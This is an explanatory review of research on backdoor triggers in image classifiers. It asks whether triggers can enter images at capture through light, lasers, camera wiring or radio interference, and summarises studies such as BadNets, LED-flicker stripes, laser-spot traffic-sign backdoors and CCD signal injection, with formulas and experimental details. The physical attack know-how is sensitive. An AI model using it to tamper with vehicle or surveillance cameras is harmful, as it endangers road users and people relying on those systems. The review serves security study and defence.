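# Can attackers put backdoor triggers into images at the moment of capture?

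## What is an image backdoor, and where could a trigger enter before training?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine learning model picks up during training and shows only when its input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In a vision model, the trigger can be a white square in one corner of the picture, a sticker on a road sign, a pair of sunglasses, or a faint change spread over every pixel. The attacker tampers with some of the training images so that the model learns to link the trigger with an output the attacker has chosen. On pictures without the trigger, the model works about as well as one trained on untampered images. Ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor because a test set collected in good faith contains no trigger.

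An attacker first plants the trigger by getting triggered images into the training data, so that the model learns the backdoor, and later activates the backdoor by presenting the trigger to the finished model. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. An evasion attack fools an untampered model with a specially altered input and needs no access to training.

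Most researchers add triggers to both the training images and the live input by editing image files. An attacker might instead put the trigger in front of the lens or insert it inside the camera, before any image file exists. The difference matters because many published attacks assume the attacker controls exact pixel values in the stored training images and the live input, and an outsider may control neither. If scenes and cameras can carry a trigger just as well, guarding the image files will not keep backdoors out. Otherwise, only insiders can carry out many of the published attacks.

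### The patch formula and what researchers measure

The simplest trigger overwrites a patch of the image. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, give the usual formula, which with t for the trigger reads:

`x' = (1 - m) * x + m * t`

Here x is the original image as an array of pixel values, t is an array of the same size that holds the trigger, and x' is the tampered image. The mask m, also the same size, holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the asterisk means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A pixel is unchanged where m is 0, replaced by the trigger's pixel where m is 1, and a mix of the two for values in between. With m at 0.2 everywhere, each pixel is 80% original and 20% trigger, which leaves a faint copy of the trigger over the whole picture.

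Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran about the smallest possible version of this attack. They used MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their trigger was a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner, so m is 1 at nine pixels and 0 at the other 775. They stamped it onto 400 of the 8,000 training images (5%), all showing digits other than zero, and changed their labels to "0". Then they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

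The 5% is the poisoning rate, the share of training images that the attacker has tampered with. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that produce the output the attacker wants. Khan and Abusaqer counted only images whose true class was not zero, since classifying a zero as a zero isn't evidence that the trigger worked. The attack success rate on the forest was 100%. Its accuracy on clean images was 94.80%, against 94.75% for the same kind of forest trained on clean data, a difference of one image in the 2,000-image test set.

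Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, treat the change in clean accuracy as a measure of stealth. Comparing a backdoor with random mislabeling shows why. When Khan and Abusaqer gave 20% of the MNIST images random wrong labels, a logistic regression model lost seven percentage points of accuracy, which any tester would notice. A backdoor at the same 20% rate lowered that model's accuracy by only a quarter of a point, and the model classified 98.8% of triggered images as zeros.

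This example is simplified. The corner of an MNIST picture is black, so nothing else appears where the white square goes, but photographs have no such reserved spot. The formula also works only if the attacker knows the pixel grid and can write to it. A trigger defined by exact pixel values or positions is a pixel-level trigger. A physical trigger is an object, a sticker or a light in the scene, and its size, place and colour in the image vary from one photograph to the next. Abbasi and colleagues use a more general notation that covers both, T(x; τ), an operation on the image whose parameters τ can differ for every picture.

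### BadNets and the yellow note

NIST credits Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, with the first backdoor poisoning attack. They gave the attacker broad control in their threat model, the description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A customer outsources a model's training to a malicious company, which may add images, choose labels, change the training settings, or even set the model's weights by hand, as long as the model passes the customer's accuracy checks.

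They started with MNIST too, where one bright pixel in the corner worked as a trigger. For every pair of source and target digits, the model failed to give the attacker's chosen answer on at most 0.09% of triggered images.

The better-known experiment used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. Gu and colleagues used the dataset's box around each sign to paste a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note in proportion to the sign, onto pictures of stop signs, and changed the label to "speed limit". They could not tilt the square to match the sign, because the dataset does not record angles. The model trained on this data read 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the backdoor, though its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from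 88.3% to 82.9% while its accuracy on warning signs rose. Part of the effect survived retraining. After a simulated customer had adapted a backdoored model to Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean pictures and 61.6% on triggered ones.

The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

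That photograph shows a backdoor being activated through a camera, but the backdoor had been planted earlier, by pasting squares into the image files and changing their labels. It is also only one picture of one sign, and the 95% is the model's confidence in that picture, not a success rate over many. Still, a trigger learned from pasted pixels worked at least once as a real piece of paper photographed in daylight.

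Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, found that attacks with a fixed trigger become far less effective when the trigger's appearance or position at test time differs from what the model saw in training. The traffic-sign data may have helped that attack work, since the signs appear at many sizes and the pasted squares were scaled with them. Evidence that a trigger can activate a backdoor at test time therefore says little about whether it could plant one during training, or the reverse, unless the experimenters also checked that the training and test triggers match.

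### From scene to training set

Suppose a car's camera photographs that stop sign and the picture ends up in a training set. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) describe the first part of that process in *SoK*, a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles.

Light from the sign passes through one or more lenses and reaches the image sensor. The sensor's light-sensitive elements measure brightness but not colour, so a colour filter array sits on top of them. The most common array, the Bayer pattern, repeats a block of one red, one blue and two green filters, and each element measures only the colour that its filter lets through. A readout circuit then turns the measurements into digital numbers. In the widespread CMOS sensors, it often works line by line, an arrangement called a rolling shutter, so the top and bottom of the picture show slightly different moments. The sensor chip may already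 crop the image, correct defective pixels or reduce noise.

The sensor sends the numbers over a data link, which typically follows the Camera Serial Interface 2 (CSI-2) standard. A component wired into this link can substitute a different video, and the device will accept it as coming from its own camera. According to *Signing Right Away* (2025), the hardware for this is commercially available.

The image signal processor (ISP), at the far end of the link, is the hardware or software that turns raw sensor values into a viewable picture. Its main task is demosaicing, which uses neighbouring pixels to estimate the two colours that the filter blocked at each pixel. Two thirds of the colour values in a finished photograph are therefore estimated rather than measured. The ISP also reduces the number of brightness levels, corrects colour and tone, removes noise, and may scale or crop the image.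 It often compresses the result in a way that discards detail. The capture stage ends when the device stores the first image file.

Somebody then uploads the file, or a company collects it from the vehicle and pools it with pictures from other contributors. An annotator draws a box around the sign and types "stop". Finally, the training software shrinks the image to the model's input size. If a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shrinks to 224 pixels by plain averaging, each final pixel blends about 320 original ones, so a single altered pixel in the original contributes about 0.3% of the final pixel's value.

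The point of entry determines how much processing a trigger must survive. A sticker in the scene passes through every stage. A false signal on the data link skips the lens and the sensor but still passes through the image signal processor. An edit to the stored file undergoes little besides resizing, which an attacker who knows the final size can allow for.

Security research covers this chain unevenly. Of the 42 security papers that Kühr and colleagues reviewed, 14 concern the physical world in front of the camera and 15 concern the sensor layer, which includes the lens. Only five concern the ISP, one of which deals purely with defence, and only one paper attacks the connection between camera and processor. The survey sorts the attacks into eight classes, none of which is training-data poisoning, so nearly all of this work is relevant at most to activating a backdoor.

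### Three kinds of access, two jobs

An attacker can have one of three kinds of access between the scene and the stored image. Scene access is control over what the camera photographs, including how the subject is lit. Camera access is control over the camera's hardware, wiring or software, up to the point where the image is first saved as a file. File access is control over stored images. An attacker can use each kind of access to plant a backdoor or to activate one, which gives six cases.

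| | Scene access | Camera access | File access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planting** | Special LED light falls on a face while a recognition system registers it | Pictures from one particular phone bring that phone's fingerprint into the training set | The attacker edits images and uploads them for others to train on |
| **Activation** | A yellow Post-it note on a stop sign | False frames replace the camera's own on a car's internal network | A script stamps a white square onto test images |

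Backdoor studies usually assume that the attacker can edit image files. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023), the attacker inserts triggers into part of a clean dataset and puts it on the internet, where victims download it and train on it without knowing about the triggers. Experimenters usually add the triggers that activate the backdoor in software too. Khan and Abusaqer made their triggered test images by stamping the same square in the same corner, without using a camera. According to *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), most work up to then used digital triggers like these.

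The LED example comes from *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020). The attacker installs modified lamps beforehand, and their light puts coloured stripes on the victim's face in the registration photograph. Later the attacker stands under similar light, and the system identifies them as the victim. The attack worked on two commercial systems and needs no access to the network or its training data. Whether it counts as planting under a strict definition is debatable, because face recognition systems commonly keep registration photographs as references for comparison and do not retrain the network on them. The striped photograph may therefore never have changed the model, although the trigger did enter the system's stored data through light alone.

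The phone example has a different weakness. In *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging* (2023), the trigger is the camera fingerprint, the traces that one particular phone leaves in its pictures. No one has to add anything to the image, so this is close to a pure capture-stage trigger. But the attacker also has full control over the training and data processing. The experiment shows that a model can learn such a trigger. It doesn't show whether an attacker who controlled only the camera could plant one.

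*STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) describes a tool that sits between a car's camera and its driver-assistance software. It can replace whole frames, a horizontal stripe, or a patch of the picture. The prototype inserted stop signs and red lights, and an object detector reported them. The detector had no backdoor and correctly identified what was in the altered frames. From the same position, an attacker could just as easily insert a trigger to activate a backdoor in the model, if it had one.

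Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, divide access somewhat differently, into physical, remote and privileged. They say poisoning generally requires privileged access to a data or model pipeline, while an attack on the input may need only a printed patch and a line of sight to the camera. They list one route that avoids the stored files, which is to intercept the data while a fleet is still collecting it. Researchers disagree about how realistic any of this access is. *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (2022), for example, dismisses the idea that sensors could add precise perturbations to a whole image.

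### Who writes the label

Every pasted-square attack described so far also changed the images' labels. Researchers call such poisoned images dirty-label, and those that keep their correct labels clean-label. This distinction matters a great deal to an attacker at the capture stage, because images are labeled later, usually by someone else.

In the yellow-note example, suppose an attacker sticks notes on stop signs and waits for a mapping car to photograph them. The annotator correctly labels the pictures "stop", so the model learns that a stop sign with a yellow note is still a stop sign, which is the opposite of what the attacker wanted. To plant the backdoor with clean labels, the attacker has to put the notes on speed-limit signs, so that the model associates yellow paper with the label "speed limit". When the attacker later puts a note on a stop sign, the note must outweigh everything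 else in the picture that indicates a stop sign. Someone who uploads a photograph with its caption, or gives a name at a face registration, may control the label too, but that control comes from the upload or registration, not from the camera.

NIST calls this restriction the label limit. It regards clean-label attacks as more realistic, but they typically need more poisoned samples. Wu and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They stamped a patch onto 1% of the images, picked at random from the target class, and left the labels alone. The attack success rate was 37%. Khan and Abusaqer always got at least 96% with false labels, but they used much simpler pictures, other models and at least five times the poisoning rate, so the labels cannot account for the whole gap. They surely account for some of it, because a model that can already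 recognise a cat from its ears gains little in training by also linking the patch to "cat".

Wu and colleagues raised the figure to 82% by poisoning only images that a model kept getting wrong during a preliminary training run, where the patch is the easiest clue available. But an attacker with only a sticker or a lamp can't select images this way, because it requires the stored dataset and a training run over it.

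The poisoning rate can also understate how much tampering a clean-label attack needs, since all the tampered images have to come from one class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a rate of 0.2% means tampering with a fifth of the target class. With images selected at random, the attack succeeded 7% of the time at that rate. At 0.5%, half of the class carried the patch, and the attack worked about half the time. To get the same result with real photographs, an attacker would have to get the trigger into half of the dataset's pictures of speed-limit signs.

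An attacker can leave every label correct and still edit the stored image files. In *Checkerboard* (2026), the attacker can design the trigger without seeing any training images, but still writes it into stored images of the target class. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), the trigger is a real object. An employee wears a special pair of sunglasses, and the company's face recognition system misidentifies him as the chief executive. The direct way to plant this backdoor with a camera would be to photograph the chief executive in the same sunglasses. The paper assumes that the attacker cannot add such photos to the dataset but has access to a small part of the stored data.

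## Can light aimed at a scene or lens write a chosen trigger into the image?

An attacker can shine a light at a road sign, a face or a camera lens from a distance, without touching the subject, the camera or the files. A steady beam leaves a spot in the picture. A lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice can cover the picture in horizontal stripes, because most digital cameras have a rolling shutter.

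### How flicker becomes stripes

In a rolling-shutter sensor, each row starts to collect light a few microseconds after the one above it. This delay is called the row time. Every row collects light for the same length of time, called the exposure, which is usually much longer than the row time, so many rows are collecting light at any given moment.

If a lamp flashes once while the sensor is partway through a picture, only the rows collecting light at that moment pick up the flash. Those rows are next to each other, so the flash appears as a bright band across the picture. A lamp that keeps flashing produces a series of bands, and red, green and blue LEDs that flash at different moments produce bands of different colours.

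The height of a band follows from the timing. A row picks up some of the flash if it starts collecting before the lamp goes off and finishes after the lamp comes on. Its start can therefore come as early as one exposure before the lamp comes on, and as late as the moment the lamp goes off. That window is as long as the on-time plus the exposure, and one new row starts in every row time, so:

`rows touched = (on-time + exposure) / row time`

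For a row to be fully lit, the lamp has to be on for the row's whole exposure. The row must start after the lamp comes on and finish before it goes off, which leaves a shorter window:

`rows fully lit = (on-time - exposure) / row time`

If the row time is 15 microseconds, the exposure is 150 microseconds and the flash lasts 300 microseconds, the flash reaches (300 + 150) / 15 = 30 rows. Of these, (300 - 150) / 15 = 10 are lit for their whole exposure. The other 20, ten on each side, are lit for only part of it, so the band has soft edges.

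A shorter flash makes a thinner band, but even an instantaneous flash would hit 150 / 15 = 10 rows, because that many rows collect light at once. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, derive the same row count, apart from rounding, and conclude that a flash cannot hit only one row on modern sensors.

Long exposures wash the stripes out. Here is the same 300-microsecond flash at four exposures:

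| Exposure | Rows touched | Rows fully lit | Largest share of any row's exposure with the lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 microseconds | 30 | 10 | 100% |
| 1/2000 second | 53 | 0 | 60% |
| 1/750 second | 109 | 0 | 22.5% |
| 1/250 second | 287 | 0 | 7.5% |

The lamp gives off the same amount of light each time, but at an exposure of 1/250 second that light is spread over 287 rows, more than a quarter of a 1,080-row picture. Ordinary light from the scene also has much longer to build up in each of those rows. If the lamp flashes repeatedly, the wide, faint bands overlap.

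A band's position depends on when the lamp flashes relative to the start of the picture, which an outside attacker normally doesn't know. If the lamp flashes at the camera's frame rate or a whole multiple of it, the bands stay at the same height from one video frame to the next, but the attacker cannot tell which height. At other rates they drift up or down.

### How much of the image stripes can control

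Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, lit objects with a pair of colour LEDs and photographed them with a Samsung phone. Leaving out constants, their model of a pixel in column x and row y is:

`pixel(x, y) = scene(x, y) * (ambient + lamp * g(y))`

Here *scene* is how much light the surface reflects, *ambient* is the strength of the room's light, and *lamp* is the strength of the attacker's light. The last term, *g(y)*, is the lamp's average output while row *y* is exposed, from 0 for off to 1 for full power. Each colour has its own *g*.

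The attacker can shape only g, which varies by row but not by column, so every stripe runs across the whole width of whatever the lamp illuminates. The lamp also scales the brightness of what is already there, whereas a pasted patch replaces it. The same signal therefore produces different pixel values on different objects, and a black surface stays nearly black under any flicker.

Sayles and colleagues worked with phone pictures shrunk from 3,024 rows to 252 by 252 pixels, so each row of the small picture blends 12 rows of the original. The attacker therefore loses little by being unable to hit a single sensor row. The researchers held each LED setting for 120 microseconds, the time the sensor takes to move down 12 rows. This gives the attacker about 250 settings per colour, or some 750 in all, while someone editing the small image file could set 190,512 values. Exposure time reduces the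 attacker's control further, because each row averages over about four LED settings at 1/2000 second and about 33 at 1/250 second.

Sayles and colleagues attacked an ordinary image classifier with no backdoor. They used a simulation to find a flicker that would make it label a coffee mug as "perfume", wherever the stripes fell. Over a range of camera angles and distances, this worked in 84% of real photographs at an exposure of 1/2000 second and in 72% at 1/750. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 second.

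Translucent single-colour stripes can push an untampered model towards some labels but not others. In simulation, the classifier mistook a mug for perfume 99% of the time, but a rifle for binoculars only 35% of the time. A backdoor attacker wouldn't face this limit, because stripes planted in training only have to look different from ordinary pictures. The 84% therefore doesn't measure how well a striped backdoor would work, but it does show that a lamp can put planned stripes into a photograph accurately enough for a model to react to them.

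Köhler and colleagues pointed a flickering laser into the lens, using equipment that cost less than $90. Bands appeared on all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tried, from cheap home cameras to an iPhone 7. The one global-shutter camera showed no bands, as expected, because a global shutter exposes all rows at the same time and a flash brightens the whole picture. However, a single camera is weak evidence.

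Their measurements also show that the weather affects how thin a band can be. One of their surveillance cameras had a row time of 18.5 microseconds and set its exposure to 32 microseconds on a sunny day and 200 microseconds on a cloudy one. By the formula above, the thinnest possible band would be about two rows high in sunshine and 11 under cloud. After dark, exposures are too long for fine bands.

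Bright ambient light allows thin stripes but also makes them fainter. Sayles and colleagues found that their attack worked better when the LEDs supplied more of the total light, and they expected it to be used in dim or controlled indoor settings. In those settings, a camera left on automatic tends to choose a long exposure. A laser aimed into the lens is less limited by brightness, but the attacker has to keep it on the lens.

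To measure the damage to object detection, Köhler and colleagues recorded bands with a real sensor in near darkness, then overlaid them on driving and surveillance video. With 750 flashes per second and the cloudy-day exposure, one detector missed 51% of the objects it had found in the clean video, and a faster, less accurate one missed 82%. The bands' positions were random because the assumed attacker can't see the camera's output. The researchers write that hitting chosen rows would require tight synchronisation with the sensor.

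### Putting the stripes where the attacker wants them

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, achieved that synchronisation. They lit a real stop sign with flickering LEDs as a car approached at about 10 km/h. The car carried a camera from the reference design for Baidu's Apollo driving system. A sensor clamped around the camera's power wire detected the start of each frame and signalled the lamp by radio. In a separate timing test, the researchers could place a band within six rows of its intended height on a 1,088-row image sensor.

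The attack also had to track the car, because the sign moves and grows in the picture as the car gets closer. A laser rangefinder by the road measured the distance, and the system adjusted the flicker to keep the same stripes on the sign. With both the rangefinder and the clamp, the classifier read the stop sign as "priority road" in 83% of frames on average, at distances of 10 to 32 metres. Without the clamp, it still misread the sign in about 82% of frames, but the attacker could no longer choose which wrong label it gave, and the most common wrong label appeared in only about half of the frames.

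Placing the pattern precisely requires attaching the clamp to the victim's car, which Guo and colleagues suggest a dishonest mechanic could do. An attacker who can only light the scene can produce the right pattern but won't know its height in the image. A laser attack that turns red traffic lights green in the image has similar requirements. According to *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), the attacker must synchronise the laser with the camera and track the car.

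In Guo and colleagues' indoor tests on a scale model, the attack aimed at a chosen label failed completely at an exposure of 1/250 second. Sayles and colleagues' attack had also stopped working at longer exposures than that. Guo and colleagues argue that this is not a major obstacle on the road, because car cameras usually need exposures shorter than 1/500 second to avoid motion blur. Direct sunlight on the sign is a bigger problem, and the system can attack only one car at a time.

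A backdoor might not need the clamp, because if the attacker's training images contain stripes at every height, the model can learn to respond to them wherever they land. None of these three studies tested this, since they all attacked models without backdoors. *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* describes a face-registration attack that used LED stripes as a trigger, but at close range and on a subject standing still.

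### Cameras that merge several exposures

Many phones, security cameras and cars use a form of high dynamic range (HDR) imaging that takes several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merges them to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed pulsed light at eight camera platforms, most of them with some form of HDR processing. The pulses add more light to some exposures than to others, so the camera merges inconsistent exposures.

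The results differed widely between cameras. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were at least 80% darker than under a steady light of the same measured strength. Frames from a Raspberry Pi camera were typically more than four times as bright as under the steady light. A driver-assistance camera in a parked car, with the lamp three metres in front of it, recorded glare and a dark horizontal band. The attack required no synchronisation, but it weakened quickly with distance. On the iPhone, the change in brightness at eight metres was about a fifth of the change at two metres.

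This attack gives only crude control over what a trigger looks like. The attacker chooses when to disturb the image, but the camera's processing determines whether it turns dark, bright or striped. A trigger prepared for one camera model could look completely different on another. Domeke and colleagues also don't expect the attack to work on sensors that capture bright and dark detail in a single shot.

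There is less evidence on flicker-resistant sensors. One way camera makers handle flickering LED signs and headlights is to lengthen the exposure, which by the arithmetic above should also smear out an attacker's stripes. None of the three rolling-shutter studies reports a test with flicker suppression on.

### Backdoors that a light can activate

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LASERGUIDER*, used a simpler trigger, a coloured laser spot on a traffic sign. The spot doesn't depend on the shutter, so the attacker doesn't have to time the laser. It also stays in place on the sign as a car approaches, so the attacker doesn't have to track the car.

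To plant the backdoor, Xu and colleagues took 16,130 pictures of Chinese traffic signs and chose 806 (5%) at random. They used software to draw a laser spot onto each one and changed the picture's label to "stop and yield". They say an attacker could photograph real spots instead, but that this would take a lot of work.

They then tested the backdoor with 676 photographs of real signs under a real laser. One person stood more than 30 metres from the sign and shone a laser pointer at it, adjusting the size of the spot and keeping it off any black lettering. Another photographed the sign with a phone from 5 to 30 metres away. The researchers cropped each picture so that the sign filled most of it. The attack success rate was between 90.5% and 95.3%, depending on the colour of the laser. A model trained on clean data never gave the attacker's answer for these photographs, so the spot worked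 because of the planted backdoor, not because it made the signs hard to read.

Those rates are probably somewhat optimistic, and fresh photographs could well give lower ones, because Xu and colleagues chose the settings for the drawn spots by measuring success on the same photographs that they used for the final result. Their first attempt, with every drawn spot in the centre of the sign, succeeded less than 40% of the time. They then adjusted the spots' position, size, opacity and central brightness. Position mattered most, and the attack worked better when the drawn spots were scattered at random, which taught the model to ignore where the spot was. The same approach might make up for the unknown height of stripes.

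Colour was a reliable part of the trigger. A model trained to respond to red spots gave the attacker's answer for only 5% of the pictures with green spots of the same shape. The researchers also trained one model to read red spots as "stop and yield" and green ones as a speed limit, with success rates of 80% and 85%. Some failures came from overexposure. A blue spot that was too bright looked like the slanted arrow on a different Chinese sign, and the model gave that sign's name.

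Xu and colleagues also tried replacing between 10 and 50 of the drawn spots in the training set with photographed ones. The success rate fell each time, and they suggest this is because drawn spots can cover a wider range of appearances. Even 50 photographs would be only 6% of the poisoned images, so the experiment doesn't show how well a backdoor planted entirely with photographed spots would work. It does suggest that training with real triggers is not necessarily better preparation for real triggers in use.

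Another drawback is that people can see the laser and trace it back to the attacker, according to *FIGhost* (2025), which proposes fluorescent ink instead.

In *Flashy Backdoor*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2024) tested light triggers on event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures. Each pixel works independently and, when the light on it changes, reports its position, the time, and whether the light became brighter or darker. A steady spot of light produces a burst of reports when it appears and then nothing, because the pixels adapt to the new brightness. The trigger therefore has to flash, with pauses long enough for the pixels to reset.

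The researchers again planted the backdoor digitally. They took existing event-camera recordings of people making hand gestures, inserted artificial flashes that covered the whole field of view, and trained models on the result. For the physical test, they made 78 new gesture recordings while flashing a real light at the camera. They used either a household torch 20 cm from the sensor, at a 45-degree angle, or a laser pointer. At greater distances the torch beam spread too much to produce the trigger. The laser pointer worked equally well from several positions and distances.

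The attack succeeded 32% to 98% of the time, depending on how closely the artificial flashes resembled the real ones. It worked best with three flashes that contained both brightening and darkening, as most of the real flashes did. With three flashes that contained only one kind of change, it succeeded 46% or 61% of the time. A model without a backdoor gave the attacker's answer in 9% of the flashed recordings.

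The flash fills the view, so this trigger has no shape. The attacker controls its rhythm and the mix of brightening and darkening. Aim hardly matters for the torch, but at 20 cm the attacker is very close to the camera.

### From stripes and spots to pixels

Light would reproduce some published triggers fairly well. A laser spot can work much like the yellow note on a stop sign, and it disappears when the attacker switches the laser off. Coloured bands could work on a rolling-shutter camera with a short exposure, if the model has learned to respond to them at any height in the image.

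A flickering lamp cannot draw the white 3-by-3-pixel square in the corner of an MNIST digit, because it produces a band across everything it lights up. A laser can make a small mark on a sign, but the mark stays fixed to the sign, so it lands on different pixels whenever the camera moves. Patterned light gives the attacker more control over the mark's shape. Guo and colleagues mention earlier work that projected patterns into a camera through reflections inside its lens, but this requires the attacker to aim the light into the lens.

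Faint triggers that give every pixel its own value are harder to write with light. An attacker using flickering light can choose a few hundred settings per colour, but each applies to an entire row and the exposure blurs them together. A spot of light lets the attacker choose only a colour, a size and a rough position. To set individual pixels, the attacker would have to interfere with the signal after the sensor has turned light into numbers.

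## Can interference with the sensor or its wiring set chosen pixels?

An image sensor turns light into electric charge, and the picture then travels through the camera as an electrical signal. Every metal conductor along the way acts as a weak antenna, so a nearby radio transmitter can add charge or voltage to the signal. The attacker doesn't need a line of sight to the camera.

How much control an attacker has over the pixels depends mainly on the sensor. Researchers have used radio signals from a few centimetres away to draw whole pictures in the output of an older type, the charge-coupled device (CCD). In the CMOS sensors that most cameras now use, radio interference mostly produces coloured bands and damaged rows. The one group to test this kind of attack on a backdoored model used a CMOS camera and connected its attack device directly to the wiring.

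### How interference turns into brightness

All the pixels of a CCD collect light at the same time. The sensor then moves their charges out row by row, and within each row pixel by pixel, to a single circuit that amplifies and measures them. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, give the brightness of a pixel under attack as:

`brightness = gain * (charge from light + charge from interference)`

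The circuit measures the sum of the light signal and the interference and cannot separate them. In a dim room the camera raises the gain, which amplifies the interference along with the light. Pixel brightness has an upper limit, so the attacker can't make a white pixel any brighter.

The pixels reach the circuit in a fixed order, so timing determines which of them the interference changes. If rows and columns count from zero at the top left, the pixel in column x of row y arrives at:

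`time = (y + x / columns) * row time`

Row time is the time the camera takes to read out one row. An attacker who varies the radio signal's strength as the camera reads out the pixels can draw a picture line by line, much as a broadcast signal did on older televisions.

The timing must be far more exact than with a flickering lamp. The industrial camera that Köhler and colleagues used for most of their tests measures 36 million pixels per second, or one every 28 nanoseconds, so a timing error of one microsecond moves the pattern 36 pixels sideways. On a rolling-shutter camera with a row time of 15 microseconds, the same error would move the lamp's band of light by less than a tenth of a row.

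### Drawing pictures in a CCD camera

Köhler and colleagues put the camera in a dark, shielded box with an antenna 3 cm away and turned its gain up to the highest setting. They then transmitted an image of a security conference's banner at 100 milliwatts. The lettering and a city skyline appeared in the camera's picture, and Google's image-recognition service read the conference's name from it.

The attacker they had in mind cannot see the camera's output and doesn't know when a frame begins, so the injected picture landed in a random place and often ran into the next frame. The attacker couldn't choose its colours either, because a shift of one pixel moves the signal from, say, a green filter to a red one. According to the researchers, the attacker could only brighten pixels. At 100 milliwatts the effect disappeared beyond 50 cm.

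They also tried the attack with a light on in the box and two barcodes in front of the camera, this time sending random noise. The noise was barely visible in the picture, but at one camera setting it left the barcodes readable in only 1% of frames. Disrupting a barcode takes much less control than drawing a trigger, so this result is weak evidence about whether the attack could add a backdoor trigger.

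Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GhostShot*, overcame most of these limits. They first found a way to darken pixels. A radio signal is a wave that swings between positive and negative, and the camera samples it once per pixel. If the wave completes a whole number of cycles between one pixel and the next, every sample catches it at the same point in its cycle:

`added to every pixel = V * sin(φ)`

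V is the strength of the signal where it enters the circuit, and φ is its phase, the point it has reached in its cycle. At a phase of 90 degrees, the attacker adds V to each pixel, and at minus 90 degrees, the attacker subtracts it. The injected letters had a brightness of 120 against a background that averaged 181, on a scale of 0 to 255.

Colour takes one more step. If the wave completes an extra half cycle between pixels, its sign flips each time:

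`added to pixel n = (-1)^n * V * sin(φ)`

The colour filters over each row of pixels alternate between two colours. In a red-green row, the flipping signal raises the red pixel values and lowers the green ones, or the reverse. By choosing V and φ separately for the red-green and green-blue rows, the attacker can produce any hue, but not every level of saturation.

Ren and colleagues timed their attack by picking up the faint radio signals that a camera's circuits give off as they read out a picture. These signals reveal when each frame and each row begins. The attacker then waits for the pixel's arrival time, calculated from the formula and corrected for delays in the equipment. An attacker close enough to pick up these signals can therefore avoid the lack of synchronisation that Köhler and colleagues had treated as the realistic case.

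The researchers injected patterns into 15 commercial CCD cameras, all in their original metal cases and with default settings. The attack could brighten an area by 114 to 156 levels in the nine analogue surveillance cameras, depending on the model. The six digital cameras were harder to influence, with maximum increases of 41 to 103 levels.

The injected pictures fooled software that had no backdoor. More than ten scanning systems decoded injected QR codes. In 60 dark scenes, three object detectors found at least 96% of the injected cars and all of the injected people. Forty volunteers asked to pick out the altered pictures from a mixed set were right 58% of the time, not much better than guessing.

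Most of these tests used an amplifier rated at 100 watts from 7 cm away. With a directional antenna, the researchers reached one metre. By their formula, the power needed for the same effect grows with the square of the distance, so one metre takes about 200 times as much power as 7 cm unless a better antenna makes up some of the difference.

Neither group tried to activate a backdoor, but a small white square in a chosen corner should be easier to inject than a readable QR code. When software shrinks a picture from 1,280 by 960 pixels to 224 by 224, each new pixel averages about 24 original ones, so the square could be off by a pixel or two in the original without much effect. A faint trigger with its own value for every pixel would be harder to inject. Ren and colleagues had to adjust the colours and contrast of their pictures in advance, using a camera of the same type, because the target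 camera's processing changed them. Even small errors in that adjustment could change pixel values more than a faint trigger does.

### Why most cameras are harder to control

CMOS sensors have almost entirely replaced CCDs in phones, cars, shops and surveillance, according to Köhler and colleagues. *CMOS imaging sensors market bounces back to growth* (2025) reports that sales of CMOS sensors reached $23.2 billion in 2024, with smartphones by far the largest use. A training set of road scenes or faces collected today will therefore contain few CCD pictures, if any. CCDs remain in use in astronomy, microscopy, industrial inspection and some barcode scanners, so a training set of medical images could contain more. Ren and colleagues injected a pattern resembling cancer cells into the pictures from two microscopes fitted with CCD cameras.

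A CMOS sensor amplifies the charge inside each pixel, so there is little wiring where interference can build up before amplification. Köhler and colleagues tried their attack on a webcam and a surveillance camera with CMOS sensors, again from 3 cm away, and could not change the picture. Ren and colleagues saw nothing like their CCD results in CMOS cameras.

The data link to the processor is more exposed. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) aimed radio pulses at CMOS cameras and corrupted the image data on its way from the sensor. On the Raspberry Pi, a small computer they used to study the effect, the receiving chip discards any row with errors it cannot correct, and the next good row moves up to take its place.

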